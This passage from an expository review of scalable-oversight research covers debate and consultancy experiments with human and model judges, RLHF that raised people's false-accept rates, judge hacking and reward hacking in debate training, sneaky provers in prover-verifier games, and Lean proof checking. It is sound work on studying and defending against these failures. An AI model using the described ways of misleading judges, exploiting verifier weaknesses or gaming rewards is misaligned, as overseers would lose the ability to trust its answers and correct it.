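Researchers usually report the judges' accuracy, but soundness depends on the false-accept rate, which is how often a judge accepts the wrong answer when an AI argues for it. In debate, one debater always defends the wrong answer, so judges who are right 70% of the time have a false-accept rate of 30%. In consultancy, accuracy doesn't determine the false-accept rate. Experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant is right 50% of the time but has a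 false-accept rate of 100%. A judge who ignores the consultant and tosses a coin has the same accuracy but a false-accept rate of 50%.

### Early debates about a hidden text

Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single consultant advises the judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues used a similar arrangement in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single consultant was, because they agreed more often with persuasive consultants, including those who were wrong.

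In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

A text hidden from the judge helps the honest debater, who can quote it to support a claim. Some of these experiments let debaters cite verified quotations, so the judge could be sure that the quoted words were in the text, however persuasive the argument around them. Many real disputes have no such check. Later experiments also recorded what each judge believed before the debate, which shows whether a correct verdict came from the debate or from that earlier belief.

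### A wrong adviser with and without an opponent

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. Each judge said whether a claim about COVID-19 was true, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The AI systems could cite reference material. The study included 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

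Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%. Consultancy left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 61% before and 60% after, because two large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

| The consultant argued for | Sessions | Judges who agreed beforehand | Judges who agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 39% | 63% |

When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it in 144 of 230 sessions, a false-accept rate of 63%. In debate, 37% of judges supported the wrong answer beforehand and 30% did afterwards, so adding an opponent cut the false-accept rate by about half.

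Even without an opponent, consultants had some advantage when they argued for the right answer. They won over 62 of the 83 judges who had disagreed with them (75%), compared with 71 of 140 (51%) when they argued for the wrong answer. But a proof system is far from sound if a lone prover can convince half of the doubters of a false claim.

Judges with mainstream beliefs were easier to mislead than sceptics. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer left 71% of mainstream judges with that answer, compared with 53% of sceptics. People who trust scientific consensus may also trust an adviser who cites scientific papers, though the experiment did not test this. Before debate, the two groups were almost equally accurate, with mainstream judges getting 64% of answers right and sceptics 62%, so a judge's general outlook was a poor predictor of whether they would get a particular claim right.

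Judges who began with at least 70% confidence in the right answer were also less likely to switch to the wrong one after debate (13%) than after consultancy (27%).

### People who start from a false belief

Carro and colleagues tested debate on subjects that most people know little about, chosen so that roughly half of the judges would start with a false belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics. For example, a participant first said whether humans had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft, then chose between two accounts of US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. The participant then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one account, and chose again.

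The five experiments covered debate, consultancy and several forms of group judgement, and produced 507 human decisions. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy, so nobody could learn from earlier ones how the debaters behaved. The main debate experiment had 92 judges.

| Judge's general belief at the start | Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Sided with the wrong debater |
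|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 42.4% |

After the debate, 19 of the 54 judges who had started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and 4 of the 38 who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. If the judges had just been guessing again, the two groups would have switched at about the same rate, so debate helped. The gain is statistically significant.

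With only 92 judges, their 57.6% accuracy has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the result doesn't show that they did better than chance. Judges who began with a false belief still sided with the wrong debater more often than not.

Consultancy did not improve judges' accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. If half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted wrong answers about as often as right ones. The judges' average confidence still rose from 57% to 73%, more than it did after debate. The evidence in favor of debate is the change in accuracy within each group, because chance could explain the difference between the two groups' final accuracies.

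Carro and colleagues also asked a separate group about a related statement that the debate had not covered. The group's accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, close to the final accuracy in the main experiment. This similarity suggests that people learned something about the topic, but the gain is not statistically significant.

These rates are for an opponent that was not trained against these judges and could not choose which false claim to defend. The rules also made its job harder. The debater defending the false account of US policy had to argue consistently that reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed, while the other debater could cite Concorde. A prover that could choose its false claim would probably choose one that was harder to refute.

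Some judges may also have been right when the researchers marked them wrong. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist checked them. For example, they count it as true that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

### Why 400 judges would not be enough

A judge who is right 57.6% of the time seems good enough for majority voting, which needs only an error rate below one half. By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority of about 400 such judges, if independent, would be wrong at most 1% of the time. Using that many judges might be practical for an important decision.

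But the calculation requires each judge to have a 57.6% chance of being right on the question at hand, and the experiment measured an average over many questions. Suppose that 80% of people are right on six questions in ten, and 24% are right on the other four. The average is

$$0.6 \times 0.80 + 0.4 \times 0.24 = 57.6\%.$$

A panel of 400 would almost always be right on the first six questions and almost always wrong on the other four. Its error rate would be 40%, only slightly lower than a single judge's 42.4%.

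The results by prior belief suggest that such questions exist. If judges who start from a false belief had their average 44.4% chance of being right on every question, the majority vote of 401 such judges would be wrong about 99% of the time. Carro and colleagues balanced their sample between true and false beliefs, but a random panel would reflect what the population believes about the topic. At the accuracies in the table, enlarging the panel makes the majority vote less accurate once more than about 78% of the population holds the false belief. A prover that can choose the topic would look for one where this happens.

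The experiment had 92 judges and 100 pairs of statements, so it cannot show how people divide on any one question. Having many people judge the same debate would show which questions mislead most judges.

### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues tried voting on a small scale by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. The groups never met. The researchers counted their votes afterwards, once with equal weights and once weighted by each judge's stated confidence.

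Weighted votes were right in 45.8% of groups before the debate and 65.3% after it. Plain majority votes rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Both gains are statistically significant, but they come from the debate as well as from the voting. The two methods differed by only two groups out of 72. Voting among three people cannot add much accuracy. If each were independently right 60% of the time, their majority would be right 65% of the time.

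The average again depends on what the group's members believed before the debate. After the debate, weighted votes were right in 31 of the 36 groups where most members had started with a true belief, and in 16 of the 36 where most had started with a false one. Jury theory predicts this failure in the second set, where the false-accept rate was 56%, the same as for single judges with false beliefs.

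Across the debate and discussion experiments, judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. But a system that accepted only these confident verdicts would discard almost three quarters of all verdicts, and a quarter of those it accepted would still be wrong.

In another experiment, small groups of people discussed the question in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%, but their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it).

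Carro and colleagues studied how often AI judges change their answers when they are in the minority on a panel. They instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true or a false general belief. In panels of three, minority judges who started from the true belief gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those who started from the false belief adopted it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the rates were 16.5% and 8.6%. The minority judges with the true belief switched more often even though they were more confident.

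If the pattern holds in general, discussion among similar judges makes correct dissenters give way more often than incorrect ones. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference in these uniform panels is not statistically significant once the researchers correct for the number of tests. The difference also reversed when the panels mixed different models and personas. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1% of the correct minority judges gave way, compared with 27.8% of the incorrect ones. The pattern was also absent among people in the chat rooms, where about as many switched to the right answer as to the wrong one.

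Requiring Claude panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, a net loss of 19 correct panels out of 386. About 16 panels failed to agree, and the researchers counted these as wrong, so much of the loss may come from deadlock rather than from judges talking each other into mistakes.

AI judges may also have weaknesses that people don't. Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B chose the correct statement 83% of the time when the argument for it came first and 42% of the time when the same argument came second, so order alone caused message-dependent error. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear effect of order, but debate did not improve its accuracy either. Developers who replace human judges with a model would have to measure that model's errors separately.

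### When judges know that the AI is usually right

A judge gains nothing by trusting a consultant who is right half of the time. But people who review a real AI system's work usually know that it is right more often than not, which gives them a good reason to trust it and makes its mistakes harder to catch.

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts to find out why. On questions of factual knowledge, people did best when they asked the model nothing, and each additional message was associated with a 7% drop in the odds of a correct answer. A second set of transcripts, from a stronger model, showed the same pattern.

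Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and the model is right on 70% of the rest. Together they get 82% right, even though the person checks none of the model's answers and accepts all its mistakes on the questions they can't answer themselves. If the model can correctly answer every question the person can, the pair does no better than the model alone.

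The transcripts fit this explanation but don't prove it. People may talk longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. On the other set of questions, about long stories that participants didn't have time to finish, the length of the conversation made no difference.

To limit the role of prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and knew it was right most of the time. It answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked them directly.

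| Method | Accuracy | Accepts the AI's right answers | Accepts the AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who questioned the AI | 71% | about 82% | 62.5% |
| Always accepting the AI's answer | 75% | 100% | 100% |

The participants did significantly worse than if they had always accepted the AI's first answer. They reached the right answer in only 72 of the 192 cases where the AI was wrong, and in the other 62.5% they accepted the wrong answer or remained undecided. They also failed to reach the right answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where the AI was right.

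Someone who only wants correct answers should defer to this AI, but judging its answers is better for finding out when it is wrong, because the participants caught more than a third of its errors and deferring catches none. The accuracy advantage of deferring grows as the AI improves. If the AI were right 99% of the time and people judged it as they did here, they would be right only about 82% of the time but would still catch over a third of its errors. Whether catching those errors justifies so many false alarms depends on how much harm a missed error does.

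In 20 of the 72 successes, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation after getting it wrong when asked directly, so careful questioning doesn't explain every success. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. A deceptive model that gave consistent answers would be harder to catch this way.

Half of the participants first read an argument from the model for each of the two answers, like a debate with a single round. They were right 73% of the time overall, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that chance could explain. But they gave the AI's answer less weight, raising their odds on it by a factor of about three, compared with five for the others. They also did significantly better on the questions that the AI had got wrong. Even this minimal debate therefore seems to have helped them catch errors,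 although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance.

Their main experiment gave people more time and better tools. Each of 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and half also saw its suggestions for checking that answer. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, so neither group did better than it would have by always accepting GPT-4's answer.

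Average accuracy here gives almost no information about how many of the AI's errors people caught. A judge who accepts 99% of the AI's right answers and all of its wrong ones scores 74%, as does one who accepts 85% of the right answers and catches 41% of the wrong ones. The spread of scores suggests that many participants were closer to the first type. In the group without suggestions, scores had a standard deviation of only four percentage points, as expected if most people gave the AI's answers. Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment.

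Most worryingly, people became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. This happened even in a later group of participants who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think that people gained confidence whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so someone can check several of its claims and find that they are all true.

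According to Zhang and colleagues' theorem, checks that a wrong answer would pass as easily as a right one do not change the evidence value. The participants seem to have counted such checks as evidence anyway.

Specialists thought that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions would help a non-expert. Participants who received the suggestions trusted the AI less when it was right and just as much when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods and that their results are weak evidence about the prospects of oversight in general. They did not test a debate of several rounds in which judges know which answer the AI favours.

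### Judges who each see one step

In the debate theorems, the judge decides one small step without having to understand the whole argument. To test whether people can do this reliably, the research organisation Ought (2020) split arguments into steps and showed each judge only one, a method it called factored evaluation.

The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. One person read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. They then supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with short quotations. A second reader added quotations meant to undermine each step. People who had not read the review then estimated how likely each step was to be valid. An argument passed only if every step passed.

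Each step had at least four judges, and more than seven on average. Judges of the same step disagreed widely, so the combined verdict depended heavily on how Ought turned their estimates into one. The following results are for 49 arguments with an average of 4.2 steps.

| A step passes if | False claims accepted (of 25) | True claims accepted (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| almost the lowest estimate is above 23% | 1 | 10 |
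| the 25th-percentile estimate is above 50% | 8 or 9 | 12 |
| the median estimate is above 75% | 4 | 6 |

The first rule has a false-accept rate of only 4%, but Ought chose it after seeing the results, so it would probably do worse on new arguments. It nearly gives each judge a veto, and it rejects 14 of the 24 true claims. Long reviews have the same problem. The second rule accepts about a third of the false claims.

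Ought examined nine of the false claims that passed. In eight, judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. They included no evidence that the politics was what pleased the reviewer, who in fact cared about the film's artistic treatment of history.

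Other errors came from cutting the text into pieces. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations given for it called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was too scattered for any short quotation to show this. Even a careful judge who saw only that step could reasonably accept the claim.

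The debate theorems assume that a false claim breaks down into steps, and that the judge can recognise at least one false step. Ought's judges often couldn't, partly because the second reader could object only by quoting the review, and a quotation can't show that something is missing. Ought proposed letting that reader explain the objection. This would probably help judges see real gaps, but it would also let a dishonest critic use persuasive wording to make a sound step look weak.

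## Experiments that train AI systems against a fallible judge

Soundness must hold against every prover, including one that has learned what the judge accepts. The debaters and advisers in the experiments with human judges had not trained against those judges. Researchers can get closer to such a prover with reinforcement learning, in which an AI system answers many questions, a judge scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the system's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The trained system carries over what worked on one question to the next, unlike a prover that searches privately for one argument that passes. Like any hostile test, this training can show that a judge is unsound but not that it is sound.

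### What the judged score rewards

Let $a$ be the share of the system's answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the false-accept rate. The judged score, meaning the share of all answers that the judge accepts, is

$$J = at + (1-a)f.$$

Small changes in these quantities change the score by about

$$\Delta J \approx (t-f)\,\Delta a + (1-a)\,\Delta f + a\,\Delta t.$$

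When an AI system is scored by how often a judge accepts its answers, making wrong answers more convincing always raises the score, but becoming more accurate raises it only if the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, and the system is right half of the time. Raising accuracy by one percentage point then adds 0.3 points to the score, while raising the share of wrong answers the judge accepts by one point adds 0.5. Whether accuracy or persuasiveness grows during training also depends on which is easier to learn.

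Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its judged score without getting better at the task. Researchers can measure it only on tasks with known answers, so these experiments use mathematics, programming and reading comprehension.

### People's errors before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training changes the false-accept rate of human judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually takes its scores from a reward model, a second AI system that predicts human ratings. In one task, the AI being trained answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program.

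For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on human ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two AI systems. For programming, they rewarded each program for passing its two simplest tests. This reward correlated better with people's verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49). Training used 8,525 reading questions and 2,165 programming problems.

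People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had written them before or after training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students could run the code and had ten minutes per answer.

| Task and training signal | False-accept rate before | False-accept rate after | Change in share of answers approved |
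|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

True accuracy barely changed. The false-accept rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare how well it defended wrong answers. Lack of effort doesn't explain the increase, since the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the false-accept rate rose much less.

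### Were the models able to be right?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading experiment gave the model little chance of answering correctly. The software cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500 before giving them to the model. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage.

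The model could hardly raise $a$, and a reward model without access to the passage had little basis for scoring correct answers above wrong ones, so becoming more persuasive was almost the only way to raise the score.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the judged score rose. The missing passages therefore account for most of the lost accuracy, but the original decline also depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

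The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say developers with limited computing power commonly cut off long inputs. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

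The dispute is mainly about whether ordinary training makes a model misleading. Whatever made these models misleading, the people judging them had the passages and still accepted more wrong answers after training. The study is therefore still evidence that a prover trained against a stand-in for people can raise people's false-accept rate by 18 to 24 points, but it is weak evidence that well-run training would do so. The corrected run suggests that a model learns to be accurate when it has the information it needs and the reward model can detect whether the model used it properly.

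### Debate training that spoils the judge's verdicts

Adding an opponent might help a judge distinguish correct answers from wrong ones throughout training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an early test in which models were trained to debate reading questions against copies of themselves, and the judge became more accurate. Each debater defended an assigned answer, so training could improve their arguments but not teach them to choose correct answers.

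In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its answer. A proposer solved a competition mathematics problem, a critic responded, and a judge accepted or rejected the solution. In a longer version, the proposer replied and the critic had the last word. Qwen3-30B played both proposer and critic, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. The judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B itself. Runs lasted about 100 training steps, each with 512 debates.

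With the weaker judge, debate training made the proposer more accurate on new problems than training with a judge but no critic, though less accurate than training on the true answers. With the stronger judge, all the methods performed about equally well, probably because that judge was almost always right at the start.

But the weaker judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 steps of the longer debate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge's verdicts also got worse, but more slowly. The judged score therefore fell while the true score rose, the reverse of what Wen and colleagues found.

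Accuracy can keep rising because the algorithm compares eight attempts at the same problem with one another. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct attempt is still 15 percentage points more likely to be rewarded, so training favours it. The same judge would be useless for deciding which solutions to accept, since it rejects four out of five correct ones. Training requires only that $t$ exceed $f$, whereas a proof system requires $t$ close to one and $f$ close to zero.

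Wells and colleagues attribute the bad verdicts to two features of the game: the critic gains from every rejection, deserved or not, and it speaks last. The formula suggests a further reason. The critic's reward is $1-J$, so it gains $a$ points for each point it takes off $t$ and only $1-a$ for each point it takes off $f$. The critic therefore has more incentive to mislead the judge when the proposer is more accurate. If the proposer is right 80% of the time, the critic gains four times as much per point from getting correct solutions rejected as from getting wrong ones rejected.

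The results come from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline. They suggest penalising the critic for objections the proposer can show are baseless, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously, but they do not know whether either change would keep working under further training.

### Debate compared with feedback from a judge alone

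*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports better verdicts on harder problems. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the scores. The solver was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve 67% of them itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

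In the baseline, the judge read each solution and voted on it eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In debate, a critic that shared the solver's weights commented on the solution before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the share of unfavourable votes. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress and to train a comparison model.

The baseline's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%, then fell while its judged score kept rising. Debate peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak and that result. Debate's stable accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training the baseline. The team reports training length only as a share of the whole run, and debate's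 accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through.

To track the judge, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. In the notation above it equals

$$(t-f)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{J(1-J)}},$$

so it depends largely on how much more often the judge accepts correct answers than wrong ones. It fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer in debate. A stable coefficient is good for training but doesn't determine the false-accept rate. When 75% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts 90% of correct and 40% of wrong solutions has a coefficient of 0.52, and so does one who accepts 70% and 10%.

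The team pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs, and treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which it admits makes the difference between debate and the baseline look more certain than it is. Debate also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower training may explain part of the delay in reward hacking.

The result also depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate in early trials. But a short limit prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly, which weakens a protection the theory relies on.

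### How the judge limits the debate

The DeepMind team also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the baseline degraded fastest, debate with one critique did better, and debate with a rebuttal did best. Adding a rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge, but with the weakened judge it brought accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with a single critique.

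In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and peak accuracy was about the same as without it. This is encouraging, but an instruction is much easier to override than a goal a model has acquired during training.

The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when the team rewarded it for doing so, so its knowledge was not the main obstacle. When they rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The team suspects that the judge was too inconsistent or too resistant to changing its verdict. This supports the theoretical point that an honest opponent can protect a judge only if the judge recognises a valid objection.

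A prover's ability to persuade a judge also carries over to unfamiliar questions. Systems trained on the judge's verdicts did almost as well with the judge on new problems as on old ones. Performance dropped much more for systems trained on true answers. The team suggests that a judge's weaknesses vary less from problem to problem than the mathematics does. If so, keeping test questions secret gives little protection, because a prover can learn the judge's weaknesses from other questions.

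Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side sped up reward hacking. Requiring the solver to write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy then declined faster than in the baseline. The judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution, so this second result does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' argument for small checks.

### Selection and labelling without training

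Training runs are expensive, so some researchers test the verdicts that debate would supply as rewards without training a model on them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker models to judge stronger ones on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. A critic could agree or disagree with each proposed answer.

Debate improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy in three of five model pairings. In those three, the false-accept rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the rate of rejecting correct answers stayed roughly the same. Reducing false accepts is more useful than reducing false rejections, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the error, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

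In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the answers less after the critic's response. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest that developers ask in advance whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The test also measures $t$ and $f$ only before either side has adapted to the judge, and the runs of Wells and colleagues show how much verdicts can change afterwards.

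*Debate with self play best of n optimization* comes closer to training by generating many arguments and keeping those that score best. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters, weaker open models as judges, and tasks in programming, logic and formally checked mathematics. Selection made the answers more accurate. Where it also began to favour arguments that exploited the judge, extra rounds of debate reduced the exploitation. Optimising the critic as well as the proposer improved results very little.

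This last finding conflicts with early trials by the DeepMind team, in which a frozen critic did no better than the baseline and training both sides seemed essential. One possible explanation is that a fixed critic can cope with selection but not with training, because selection can only pick from what a model already produces, whereas training can teach it behaviour it almost never showed at the start.

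In *When Debate Fails*, Hannah Guan and Charles Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, a protocol backed by a strong theorem, on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions, but the result was disappointing, and they describe it as a case of misaligned incentives.

### Training the verifier as well

In all these debate experiments, the judge stays the same while the debaters improve, but prover-verifier training updates both sides. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it to grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, with a large model as the prover and a smaller one as the verifier. They aimed to make correct solutions easier to check, raising $t$ while lowering $f$.

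The training alternates between two phases.

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using known answers and solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against this verifier in two roles. The researchers reward the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the "sneaky" prover for convincing wrong ones.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, for unrestricted provers, a stable outcome of an idealised version of this game has perfect completeness and soundness. They do not claim that training reaches this outcome. In practice they settle for a relaxed form of soundness, in which the verifier rarely accepts wrong solutions from a prover of the same type that has had limited training.

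Soundness can then be measured by how long a prover must train before it can fool the verifier. This training time grew from round to round. When the verifier used a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's power could still be fooled until the fourth round of retraining. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a similar model can predict its mistakes more easily.

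The researchers also gave people a short time to check solutions, 45 seconds in one test. When the researchers trained the prover only to be correct, people became slower and less accurate at checking its work. Over successive rounds of prover-verifier training, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's, but that result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed.

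The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than a prover trained only for correctness, about 60% compared with 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only for correctness. A translator then rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator again tries to get wrong answers accepted.

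In Kim and Lee's test with small models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. Their version of the older method reached only 22.3%, but it had to write its proof without reasoning first, which may explain much of the difference. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check, so their result shows only that the loss of accuracy can be avoided.

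Both methods need known answers to retrain the verifier. For questions that nobody can answer reliably, developers could train the verifier on easier questions and hope that it stays robust on the harder ones.

### What model judges show about people

Researchers use model judges partly because people are too slow. One run by Wells and colleagues involves about 51,000 debates. A person who spent five minutes on each would need more than 4,000 hours to judge them all. None of the training runs above used people's live verdicts as the reward.

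Model judges are most useful for showing that a protocol can fail. If a prover learns to exploit a model judge under a given set of rules, those rules don't prevent exploitation, and developers should expect people to be at risk too. Some evidence suggests that this risk carries over from model judges to people. Wen and colleagues trained their models against automatic stand-ins for human judges, and Kirchner and colleagues trained theirs against small verifiers, but in both cases the training also changed the errors people made.

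Success with a model judge is limited evidence about how human judges would perform. The DeepMind judge and solver had similar designs and training data, so the gap between them may differ from the gap between a person and a much more capable AI. A frozen model also makes the same kinds of mistakes throughout training, while people who meet the same deception hundreds of times may learn to recognise it, or may tire and stop looking.

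Even the direction of an effect can differ between judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate made people more accurate, but its effect on models varied. When the models were not told to adopt a prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that chance might explain. A false-accept rate measured on one model is therefore a poor estimate of another model's rate, and a worse estimate of a person's.

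These limits matter less if developers intend to use a model as the judge anyway. The DeepMind team expects each generation of models could judge the next, and Wells and colleagues think developers may prefer to use their most capable model. People would then judge a small sample of debates, and developers would train the model judge to agree with them. The experiments would measure the right kind of judge, but that judge could learn any mistakes that people consistently make in the sample.

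## What deployed systems show about proof checkers and user ratings

Mathematicians and AI companies already check many AI-generated proofs with Lean, a programming language for writing and verifying mathematics that comes close to the sound verifier described in theory. OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT models partly on ratings from users, who act as verifiers but can make mistakes and have no list of steps to check.

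### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that type, called a proof term. People and AI systems rarely write the full term themselves and instead use tactics, small programs that fill in steps, from which Lean builds the term. A program called the kernel then works out the term's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement. The formal statement corresponds to $x$ in the definition of NP, the proof term to the certificate $w$, and the kernel to the verifier $V$.

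Lean's designers keep the kernel small so that people can verify proofs without trusting the code behind Lean's more convenient features, as ammkrn explains in *What is the kernel?* A faulty tactic or a language model's wrong guess may produce a bad term, but the kernel should reject it. The kernel applies the same rules to every step, however long the proof is, and comments and wording don't affect the result.

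*Validating a Lean Proof*, a guide in the official Lean Language Reference, separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to trick the system. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. It describes four checks of increasing strictness.

| Check | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | An unfinished proof of the theorem itself, or honest bugs in tactics |
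| A list of the axioms used | Gaps in earlier results that the theorem relies on, or invented axioms |
| lean4checker, which replays stored proofs | Code that adds theorems without the kernel's approval |
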